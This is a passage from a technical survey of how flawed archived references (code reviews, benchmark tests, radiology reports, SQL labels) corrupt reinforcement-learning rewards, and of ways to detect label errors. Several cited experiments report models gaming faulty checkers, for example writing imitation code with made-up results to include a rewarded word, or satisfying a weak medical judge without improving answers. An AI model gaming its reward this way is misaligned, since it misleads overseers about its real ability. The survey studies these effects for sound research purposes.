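| Ambiguity | 25 | Unclear (20), or unsure whether there was a problem (5) |
| No requested action | 98 | Questions (56), remarks (32), general comments (9), chit-chat (1) |
| Missing context | 61 | Impossible to infer from the diff (44), about other lines in the file (14), other (3) |

Most of these flaws are systematic, and questions alone make up 15% of the sample. Comments in the last group may be good reviews that draw on information outside the diff.

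Earlier estimates were lower, partly because researchers defined the problem differently.

| Study | CodeReviewer pairs examined | Unsuitable | Main reasons for rejecting a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | 412 from the test set, all in Java | 32% | A person can't understand the comment, or it asks for no change |
| Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn* | 270 from the training set | 36% | The comment doesn't clearly request a specific improvement |
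| Centellas-Claros and colleagues | 383 from the training set | 48% | The comment is unclear, requests nothing, or depends on missing context |

Tufano and colleagues' headline figure is 25%, but it covers 2,291 items from the test sets of three systems, and some items tested a different task, revising code in response to a comment. Centellas-Claros and colleagues cite the two earlier estimates as 38% and 25%, which don't match the original papers.

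Without the 61 pairs that lack context, the 2026 study's share falls to 123 of 383, or 32%. The three studies therefore roughly agree on how many comments are vague or contain no request. The match isn't exact, because Tufano and colleagues found some comments unclear for lack of context.

Lu and colleagues set a much higher standard and considered only 8% of 100 CodeReviewer comments ideal as references. In an older Java collection, the figure was 3%. An ideal comment had to be well written, serve the purpose of a review, state its point instead of asking a question, and need no code from outside the diff. The rule about questions seems too strict, because a question can contain a clear request. Liu and colleagues, for example, count "Shouldn't this be an assert instead of a throw?" as highly informative.

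### Filtering with language models

Centellas-Claros and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the unsuitable pairs. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini three prompts, the most detailed of which included their new categories. The input was either the comment alone or the comment with its diff.

On the 383 pairs, the best F1 score for recognizing suitable pairs was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for random labels. The new categories made little difference. Showing the diff didn't help much either, which is surprising because judging whether a comment goes beyond the diff requires reading the diff.

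The best filter kept 167 pairs, of which 71% were suitable. This cut the unsuitable share from 48% to 29% but also discarded 40% of the suitable pairs. GPT-4o mini tended to reject too many pairs. With one prompt, it kept only 45, of which 87% were suitable, and discarded four-fifths of all the suitable pairs. Both models were already old in 2026, so a current model might do considerably better.

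### One change, several valid criticisms

Even a clear review comment can be a poor reference, because it is usually only one of several that the reviewer could have made. Suppose a function returns null, lacks a test and has a misleading name. If the reviewer mentioned only the name, a model that points out the likely crash from the null value won't match the reference.

*Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes RevAgent, a system in which five models each look for one kind of issue, such as bugs or missing tests, and propose a comment. A sixth model then picks one of the five comments. Its choice matched the category of the human reviewer's archived comment in 60% of cases overall, but in only 22% of cases where the human had reported a bug. Some of the mismatches may be good comments about a different issue.

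Reviewers can also disagree. Tufano and colleagues describe a case in which a programmer raised the importance level of a log message. The human reviewer objected to the change, but ChatGPT approved it. ChatGPT made the same point as the human reviewer in only 19 of 150 cases (13%), although Tufano and colleagues found most of its observations meaningful.

To avoid relying on a stored comment, Lu and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate comments from 1 to 10 on each of nine criteria, including whether the comment identified a problem and suggested a practical fix. The test used 1,000 pieces of code with known problems, and people rated a small sample of the results.

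The human raters always ranked GPT-4 first, though it had never trained on the archive and was given written instructions and three examples instead. The CodeReviewer model, which had trained on archived comments, scored only 2.27 out of 10 for identifying problems. The comparison is biased toward GPT-4 because its instructions included the grading criteria.

The ranking of the trained models is more informative because none of them had that advantage. Two newer models, CCT5 and AUGER, had reportedly scored higher than an older one on text similarity to past reviewers' comments. The human raters nevertheless ranked them worse, at an average of 4.03 and 5.77 out of six, compared with 2.77 for the older model.

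Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, used reviews from Code Review Stack Exchange, a site where programmers ask strangers to review their code. The person asking can mark one answer as accepted, and other users vote on all the answers. The accepted answer is also the top-voted one only half the time, so choosing the reference by acceptance often gives a different review than choosing it by votes.

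Four judges ranked three human answers and one from ChatGPT for each of 280 short requests. ChatGPT's answers ranked significantly better than even the accepted human answers. Its polished grammar may have helped, although the judges were told to ignore style. If a developer had used the accepted answers as references, ChatGPT would have lost marks wherever its advice differed from them, even where the judges preferred its advice.

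### Rewards from past comments and patches

Developers have nevertheless used archived reviews to compute rewards. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) trained a model called CoRAL with two kinds of reward. One measures how similar in meaning a generated comment is to the human reviewer's. For the other, a second model revises the code in response to the generated comment, and the reward depends on how well this revision matches the programmer's.

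The second reward depends less on wording, since two comments that lead to the same fix can both score well. But a sound comment about a different flaw leads to a different revision and will probably score badly. The stored revision can also be the wrong target. Tufano and colleagues examined 514 Java code revisions from the CodeReviewer data and found 49 in which the programmer had changed the code without addressing the comment.

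Both rewards raised CoRAL's median BLEU score, from 7.05 after fine-tuning to 7.68 with the first and as high as 8.67 with the second. BLEU measures how much wording the generated reviews share with the reference reviews, so these gains don't show that CoRAL found more real problems.

*Sphinx* (2026) bases its reward on a checklist drawn from the code changes instead of a single comment. A longer review can satisfy more items by raising more points, so the method also controls for length.

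Other systems learn to write the code change itself, called a patch. *SWE-RL* (2025) rewards a model for the textual similarity between its patch and the one the project accepted, on a scale from 0 to 1. When *SWE-RL* instead rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still near zero at the end of training. Partial credit gives the model more to learn from, but it still favors the original programmer's wording. In the orders example, `return new ArrayList<>()` and `return List.of()` both produce an empty list, but only one can match the accepted patch exactly.

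Such rewards have had mixed results. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), a text-matching reward reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning. A learned reward model improved performance substantially, though it led to more syntax errors.

*Merge-Bench* (2026) trains a model to resolve merge conflicts, which occur when two programmers change the same lines in different ways. Several resolutions may be valid, but the archive contains only one, so the model gets a small reward of 0.1 for leaving the conflict marked for a person to resolve and 0 for a wrong attempt.

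Because GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, a reward of 0.1 for deferring to a person can count as much as a full reward when the other attempts get 0. This teaches the model to defer when it can't predict the stored resolution, but a valid resolution that differs from the stored one still counts as wrong.

### Tests inherited from old projects

Judging patches by running tests, rather than by comparing their text, means two differently written patches can both pass. However, the tests usually come from the archive too. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, each task pairs a reported problem with tests from the project's own fix. According to *Probe to Generate* (2026), benchmark builders generally adopt these tests without further review.

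A programmer writes such tests to check her own patch, so they may require details that nobody else would guess. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned that many tests were too specific or unrelated to the reported problem. The company had people screen the tasks, but flaws remained. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

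Its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the flaws to using tasks from real projects. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to grade the tests, kept 461 of the 731 tasks and rejected the other 37%.

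The most thorough audit, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026), reviewed all 731 tasks with the help of AI agents and 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on the work. It repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
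| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or setup | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks (66%) overstates how many inherited tests were bad, because about half of the defects were in the grading software or setup. The first four rows add up to 212 tasks (29%), which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

The instructions for one task were to use a folder's name, and two models correctly returned "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample" because the original programmer's patch removed ".app", a step missing from the instructions. The engineers added that step to the instructions. For each such repair, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve it from the revised text alone.

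Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained. With models this capable, a flawed test can account for much of the apparent failure rate. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes a task in which three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 followed the instructions but failed the inherited tests. They passed after the researchers repaired the tests. Those correct patches would have earned zero reward if the original tests had been used in training.

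Tests can also be too weak. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added harder tests to the same benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the harder tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%.

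Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because the added tests drew on the original programmer's patch. Before the main evaluation, the researchers had to revise or remove added tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on details of that patch. In one such case, the programmer had limited some displayed text to 42 characters, and the added tests required this arbitrary limit.

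### Cleaning the data or changing the task

The best evidence for cleaning the training data comes from Liu and colleagues. They used GPT-3.5 to filter the CodeReviewer data, keeping 39,625 of the 117,739 training pairs, and fine-tuned the CodeReviewer model on those. On test comments that people had judged valid, its BLEU-4 score rose from 6.17 to 6.97. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 6.20, so the improvement came from the choice of comments. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) and *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) instead use language models to rewrite the comments.

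In Liu and colleagues' study, human raters also scored the generated comments as more informative, at 4.27 out of 5, up from 3.44. But clarification questions scored low on the rating scale, and the filter was designed to remove them, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The raters also didn't check whether the comments were correct. A model that used to generate "Why do we need this?" might now get a higher rating for specific but mistaken criticisms.

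Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that the task is badly defined, so cleaning the data isn't enough. They propose deciding in advance what counts as a valid comment, giving models more of the surrounding code and discussion, and letting them decline to comment when they lack information. Li and colleagues' results with RevAgent support giving models more context. When they examined its poor comments, they traced 48% of the failures to missing knowledge of the project, such as its coding standards.

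Cleaning makes sense for the 123 pairs in the 2026 sample that were ambiguous or requested nothing. It is less suitable for the other 61, which need input with more context, because deleting them removes examples of reviewers using their knowledge of the wider project. Neither change addresses the fact that the same code can draw several valid criticisms, so the reward would also have to accept sound comments that the original reviewer didn't make.

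Some of the questions could become useful again if the task let the model wait for the author's reply. "Why do we need this?" is a poor final answer, but the model might use it to find out whether the code is a mistake.

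## What wrong references do to reinforcement learning

The harm from wrong references in reinforcement learning depends partly on how many there are and partly on whether the model can predict the mistakes. Most experiments use mathematics, because researchers know the right answers and can corrupt them. Some models learned almost as well with 40% of their rewards reversed as with correct ones, but in other experiments a few predictable faults ruined the training.

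### Random mistakes in the reward

Suppose a grader should give each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The grader makes random mistakes, turning a 1 into a 0 with probability a, and a 0 into a 1 with probability b. A right answer then earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b, so

expected reward = b + (1 − a − b)r.

If a grader rejects 20% of right answers (a = 0.2) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1), right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Right answers stay ahead as long as a + b is below 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant b and leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − a − b. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that this factor is the grader's Youden index, the measure researchers used to compare checkers in the experiment on unmentioned findings.

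In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues worked out mathematically when such mistakes only slow learning with GRPO and when they reverse it. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, a model learns more slowly when the factor is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. Experiments with code matched these results but showed that the type of mistake also matters. At a factor of 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most of the mistakes rejected good programs and 14.6 when most accepted bad ones, compared with 20.8 without mistakes.

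Random mistakes can therefore leave a model worse off when training stops, even if it is still moving in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi cite El Mansouri and colleagues, who found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

### A mistake that stays in the archive

A wrong reference in an archive causes the same grading error every time, unlike a grader that errs at random. If the grader errs on 10% of answers, the right answer to every question still earns an average reward of 0.9, and the model can learn this with enough attempts. If 10% of the stored references are wrong instead, the right answer earns 1 on most questions and 0 on the rest, on every attempt and in every pass through the data.

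Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question with a wrong reference. Several are right, but only one matches the reference. The matching answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training makes the wrong answer more likely and the right answers less likely. If no answer matches, all eight get zero reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested both cases with 800 mathematics problems and a small Qwen model. They replaced some of the correct answers either with text the model was unlikely to write or with wrong answers it had just generated. The table gives the model's average score on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8 before training.

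| Share of references that were wrong | Wrong references the model was unlikely to write | Wrong references the model had generated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Wrong references that the model could produce did more harm at every level, though the difference was small in the middle of the range. At 90%, they left the model worse than before training.

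If voice software turns "pneumothorax" into nonsense, the error wastes some training but is unlikely to teach the model anything, because the model won't write the same nonsense. A nodule missing from the reference report is more dangerous, because any model can leave out a nodule and be rewarded for matching the report.

Even a mistake that the model can reproduce may not teach it a general rule. If nothing about a question predicts the error, matching it once doesn't help with the next question. Yang and colleagues found that when half of the references were wrong, the model at first improved about equally on questions with correct and wrong references, measured against the true answers. What it learned from the correct references carried over to the questions with wrong ones. Later in training, its accuracy on the questions with wrong references fell behind.

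### How a habit becomes a rule

A habit is different because it does help with the next question. Suppose the radiologists in one department leave small effusions out of 70% of the reports on films that show them. The reward is 1 if the generated report agrees with the reference about the effusion and 0 if it doesn't, and the model can't tell which of these films had the effusion reported. Leaving it out then earns 0.7 on average and stating it earns 0.3. If the model states it with probability q, the average reward is

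0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q.

The expected reward is highest when q, the probability that the model mentions the effusion, is zero. A model that mentioned it 30% of the time, as the radiologists do, would earn 0.58 and could earn more by mentioning it less often. Reinforcement learning therefore turns the radiologists' habit of omitting the effusion 70% of the time into a rule of always omitting it, as it could with a habit of hedging.

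The noise formula gives the same result. On these films, the reference rejects the true statement 70% of the time and accepts the omission equally often, so a and b are both 0.7 and their sum is 1.4, above the limit of 1. But if only 5% of all films show a small effusion, and the references are right about the rest, only 3.5% of the references are wrong about effusions. A developer who checked only the overall error rate would think the archive was fairly good.

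Supervised fine-tuning gives the omission a probability of 70%, matching the archive, but how often the model leaves out the effusion depends on how the developer has it choose words. With sampling, the model picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, so it leaves out the effusion in about 70% of cases. With greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable next word, so here too the omission becomes a rule.

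| Share of reports that omit a visible effusion | Fine-tuned model, sampling | Fine-tuned model, greedy decoding | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | omits 10% | omits none | omits none |
| 40% | omits 40% | omits none | omits none |
| 70% | omits 70% | omits all | omits all |

Reinforcement learning is therefore better than sampled imitation at removing occasional oversights, but worse once an omission is the majority habit.

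The greedy column treats mentioning the effusion or leaving it out as a single choice, but in practice the model generates one word at a time. Suppose 60% of reports mention the effusion, split equally between sentences that begin with "Small", "Trace" and "There". Each of these openings has a probability of 20%. If the other 40% of reports go straight to "No pneumothorax", greedy decoding picks "No" and may leave out a finding that most radiologists report.

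A fine-tuned model with greedy decoding still assigns a 30% chance to mentioning the effusion, so a developer can recover the finding by sampling several reports. Reinforcement learning teaches the rule by pushing that chance toward zero. Once every report in a group omits the effusion, correcting the reference no longer helps, because GRPO has no better report to reward.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop this process early. If the penalty has weight β and the developer uses the reward without GRPO's rescaling, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of stating the effusion by e^(−0.4/β). A model that starts by stating it 30% of the time would end up stating it about 14% of the time if β is 0.4, and less than 1% if β is 0.1. In both cases, it would mention fewer effusions than the radiologists do.

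Partial credit doesn't remove the incentive either, since GREEN also gives higher scores for doing what most radiologists do, as in the earlier nodule example. If the X-ray contains a clue, the model may learn a narrower rule, such as omitting small effusions when surgical wires from a heart operation are visible. That rule would be harder to find, because a test on a general group of patients might show only a modest number of missed effusions.

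### Building predictable errors into a checker

The clearest experiment with predictable errors is in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that had access to the right answers but contained deliberate faults. With a fault-free checker, the models improved from about 20% of the sums right to about 90%.

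Random mistakes mostly delayed learning. Predictable mistakes in which the checker rejected right answers also mostly delayed it, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, repeated English words in a way that confused the language-detection software.

Checkers did more damage when they accepted wrong answers in a predictable way. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy leveled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly, but to get "python" into its answers, the model wrote imitation computer code followed by a made-up result.

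Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on how common the rewarded behavior is at the start and whether it tends to accompany right answers. If the behavior is common and tends to accompany wrong answers, the model collapses. Omitting a visible effusion is easy, probably common in a model trained on the archive, and always wrong. We might therefore expect the model to collapse on effusions while the rest of the report stays sound.

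Another of their experiments suggests that a checker with a lower error rate can do more harm. The checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, either on both sides of it or only on one. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because it pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low. Professional habits can also cause one-sided errors. For example, a department may leave out small findings without making the opposite error of reporting findings that aren't there.

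Egashira and colleagues chose the faults they studied, so their results show what can happen but not how often it does. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi instead studied faults that already existed in a set of programming tests, which accepted some incorrect programs. They report that these faults inflated the reward during training but barely affected accuracy on separate tests. The problem also didn't grow over 800 training steps, so a model doesn't necessarily exploit every weakness in its reward.

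### The dispute over wrong and random rewards

In 2025, two groups reported that wrong rewards did surprisingly little harm. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For one version, they took the model's most common answer to each training problem, kept only the problems where that answer was supposedly wrong, and used those answers as references.

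| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| An answer labeled as wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same rewards mostly failed with models from the Llama and OLMo families, and some made those models worse. Shao and colleagues therefore doubted that the wrong references had taught Qwen any mathematics, and suggested that training had brought out something it could already do. One sign was that Qwen often worked through problems in computer code, though it couldn't run the code. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more, even when the rewards were wrong or random.

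Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that every right answer to them earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. At 50%, training failed. The noise formula predicts both results, since a and b of 0.4 leave a gap of 0.2 in favor of right answers, while 0.5 leaves none. But it can't explain Gupta and Joshi's report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

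Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model for phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking the answer. The model reached 70.21% before its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space. Like Shao and colleagues, they conclude that the model had already learned most of what it needed before this training.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the references that Shao and colleagues had treated as wrong and found that many were right. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original answer key listed only one, and in other cases the software hadn't recognized the same answer in another format. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem and checked the references against them. They excluded 16.4% of the data, which left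 12,769 problems with wrong references.

They trained the same Qwen model on the remaining references. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other mathematics tests, than after training on correct references. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on wrong references had beaten that reward by about 10 points, so much of the benefit may have come from correct answers among those references.

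Zhu and Kang also replaced the references with random numbers, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. In this test the model earns a reward only when its answer happens to match the random number, unlike a test that rewards each answer by coin toss.

"Destructive" is a little strong for the results with the model's own wrong answers as references. The average loss was 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong, and it rose steadily to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Shao and colleagues had already found a 5-point loss with supposedly wrong references compared with true ones. Zhu and Kang's correction nearly doubles that loss, which matters, but their results also confirm that a small share of scattered errors does limited damage.

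During training, the model with wrong references earned 149% more reward on average than the model with correct ones. The wrong references had come from the model's own mistakes, so they were easy for it to match. A developer who watched only the reward would have picked the worse training set. The same could happen with an archive whose writers tend to make the same mistakes as the model.

Zhu and Kang raise another objection to Lv and colleagues' experiment, which is that checkers in real use normally apply fixed rules to a stored answer, so their errors aren't random. This is a fair objection to using random reversals to model a flawed archive, but it doesn't undermine the result for random errors.

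### Why wrong answers in mathematics may be easier to survive

A month after Zhu and Kang's paper, Rahman, Shen and colleagues reported more resilience, this time to errors stored in the references (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026). They replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the references wrong, most models tested performed about as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. At 50%, Llama models got worse, as did Qwen models on graph problems, which are probably rarer in their earlier training data.

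The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A result described as "close" could still include the loss of a point or two that Zhu and Kang measured at low error rates. Rahman and colleagues also used only problems that the model had solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts, so the model could already produce the right answer to each one. And if a Qwen model can learn when 30% of the references are correct, it is more plausible that the 16% that were correct in Shao and colleagues' data helped.

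A model can still learn when 70% of its references are wrong, even though random reversals of the reward stop it from learning at 50%. This is probably because a reversal rewards every wrong answer to the question, while a wrong reference rewards only the answer that matches it. With 70% wrong references, sound reasoning is still rewarded on 30% of the questions. Careless reasoning may be rewarded less often, because its mistakes vary and often won't match the wrong references.

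This protection is weaker in medical records because many questions have only two answers. An effusion is either in the report or not, so all the wrong references for a visible effusion favor the same behavior, and the threshold is 50% instead of 70% or more. Employment tribunal claims also usually either succeed or fail. Results from mathematics may therefore make archives look safer than they are.

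They may also make the models look better than they are. Rahman and colleagues found that the vulnerable models often reached right answers through reasoning that didn't support those answers. Llama earned nearly the same reward on mathematics problems at every error rate, which suggests it was memorizing wrong answers as easily as right ones. Additional training on mathematical text and worked-out reasoning made it much more robust. A general-purpose model still learning to read X-rays may be more like Llama in mathematics than like Qwen, because it has less relevant knowledge to draw on.

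Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help at all, and some attribute the gains to the test itself. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 but barely changed Llama's or lowered it. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama could complete 3.8%. Many of the problems were evidently in Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that training with random rewards activates memorized answers.

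A later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to the algorithm instead. GRPO limits the size of each update, and this limit, called clipping, can favor what the model already tends to do, even when the rewards contain no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that account. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the clipping effect is too small and that other model families can also gain.

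*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training problems with random strings of text, kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and rewarded answers by coin toss. An OLMo model's score on separate mathematics problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Memorized test problems alone are a hard way to explain this gain. The model can't have learned mathematics from meaningless questions and random rewards, so training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

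A higher test score after training on archived records doesn't prove that the references were good. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing the result with runs that use random rewards or reward only the format. If those runs produce most of the same gain, the references have contributed little.

### Correcting human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They used BIRD, a public collection that pairs plain English questions with queries in SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. For a question such as how many customers placed an order last year, the reference is a query that should return the number. The model earns a reward if its query returns the same result as the reference, even if the two queries are written differently.

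One researcher reviewed each of 600 randomly chosen examples and proposed corrections, and another checked them. They corrected 372 of the 600, or 62%. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the originals. An algorithm designed to allow for noisy rewards didn't consistently reduce this drop in accuracy.

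The researchers used a test in which reviewers at the company Arcwise had already corrected 161 of the 498 examples. Without those corrections, models trained on the original data might have scored points for repeating the same kinds of error, which could have made the loss look smaller.

This experiment is better evidence about flawed archives than experiments with reversed rewards, because nobody designed the errors. It also shows that errors can harm larger models too. But 62% is a very high error rate, and the models went through the same 600 examples ten times, which gave them many chances to memorize mistakes. The experiment can't show how much a radiology archive with errors in 4% of its reports would harm a model trained on it.

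Zhu and Kang also didn't separate isolated errors from recurring ones. Some misunderstandings probably recur, such as counting orders when the question asks for customers, but the overall loss combines the effects of both kinds of error. To compare them, researchers could put only the recurring errors back into one copy of the corrected data and an equal number of isolated errors back into another.

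### Professional text remains mostly untested

None of these experiments used records that professionals wrote in the course of their work. Zhu and Kang say their results cover only tasks with definite answers and leave open-ended tasks to later research. Egashira and colleagues name rewards based on grading checklists as a next step. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

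The closest results in medicine concern the judge, not the reference. Gupta and Joshi cite Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained models with medical checklists and compared the judge's decisions with those of several stronger models. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited items that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model apparently learned to satisfy the judge faster than it improved its answers. This trend did not appear with a stronger judge, but no judge can fix a checklist that comes from a flawed reference.

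Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* in which researchers damaged the checklists. Reversing the items reduced a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving items out did much less harm. That smaller effect is less reassuring for rewards such as GREEN, which, unlike most checklists, penalize findings that the reference omits.

Researchers could test the habit example directly, without new readings of X-rays, by deleting some of the mentions of effusions from existing reports. They would then know exactly which references they had made wrong. Suppose 30% of the effusions are small. In one copy of the archive, they could delete 70% of the mentions of small effusions, which is 21% of all effusion mentions. In another, they could delete 21% of all effusion mentions at random, so that both copies have the same number of wrong references. They would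 then train the same model on each copy with GRPO and count the effusions it reports on new films. If the arithmetic holds, the model trained on the random deletions should still report small effusions, while the other should almost never mention them.

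## Finding flawed references

Developers who use a real archive don't know which references are wrong, unlike researchers who corrupt references for an experiment. Having experts reread every X-ray would cancel the savings that made the archive attractive. Automatic methods can pick out suspicious records for an expert to check, but each method misses certain kinds of error.

### Labels that surprise a model

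*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes how to find wrong labels in a dataset with a classifier trained on those same labels. The method needs categories, so a developer would first extract labels such as "effusion present" or "effusion absent" from the free-text reports.

The developer splits the data into, say, four parts, trains the classifier on three, and uses it to predict the labels in the fourth. Repeating this for each part gives every record a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on its label and so can't have memorized it.

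The method then sets a threshold for each label j. This is the average probability that the classifier gives to j among the records that have that label:

tⱼ = average of p(j | x) over all records x labeled j.

Suppose the classifier gives "present" an average probability of 0.80 for reports labeled "present". A report labeled "absent" is then suspicious if its probability of "present" is at least 0.80. Each label has its own threshold because classifiers are often more confident about some labels than others. If a report meets more than one threshold, the method chooses the most probable label.

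Here is how the counts might look for 1,000 reports, with thresholds of 0.80 for "present" and 0.90 for "absent".

| Label from the report | Classifier confident of "present" | Classifier confident of "absent" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (200 reports) | 120 | 8 | 72 |
| Absent (800 reports) | 15 | 560 | 225 |

The method flags the 8 and the 15 reports where the classifier confidently disagrees with the label. The 15 are possible omissions. The method also estimates the total number of errors by assuming that the undecided reports in each row have the same error rate as the others. That gives 15/575 of the 800 reports, or about 21, and 8/128 of the 200, or about 12. Reviewers can start with the reports where the classifier favors another label over the recorded one by the widest margin.

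Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, had the vaguer label "projectile". *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used the same method to choose test examples for people to check.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every error exactly, but only under certain conditions. One is that errors depend only on the true category, not on the particular case. In their tests with artificial errors, they met this condition by switching labels at random within each category. A department that reports large effusions but leaves out small ones violates it.

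Suppose the classifier can recognize small effusions and has learned how often radiologists report them. The thresholds are the same as before.

| Share of reports that omit a visible small effusion | Classifier's probability of "present" | Reports the method flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | Those that omit the effusion |
| 70% | 0.30 | None |
| 95% | 0.05 | Those that mention the effusion |

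The method flags occasional omissions because the classifier predicts a mention. If reports routinely omit these effusions, the classifier predicts the omission instead. At a 95% omission rate, the method flags the few correct reports, and a developer who deleted them would remove the only evidence in the archive that these effusions exist.

### Several readers for the same case

Comparing several people's judgments of the same case can also expose errors. The simplest approach is a majority vote, but that gives careless and careful readers equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), written with patient records in mind, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers.

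The calculation starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority view, and uses it to estimate how often each reader misses a finding or reports one that isn't there. It then re-estimates the probable answers, giving more weight to the more reliable readers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose 20% of patients have an effusion. Reader A detects 95% of effusions and raises a false alarm for 2% of the other patients. Readers B and C each detect 60% and raise a false alarm for 10%. If A reports an effusion and the others don't, the odds that the patient has one are

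(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.95 / 0.02) × (0.40 / 0.90) × (0.40 / 0.90) ≈ 2.3,

which is about a 70% chance. A majority vote would have ruled it out.

Multiplying these ratios assumes that the readers make their mistakes independently. If all three learned to ignore small effusions, the method treats their agreement as strong evidence that there is no effusion, so it too can miss errors caused by a shared habit.

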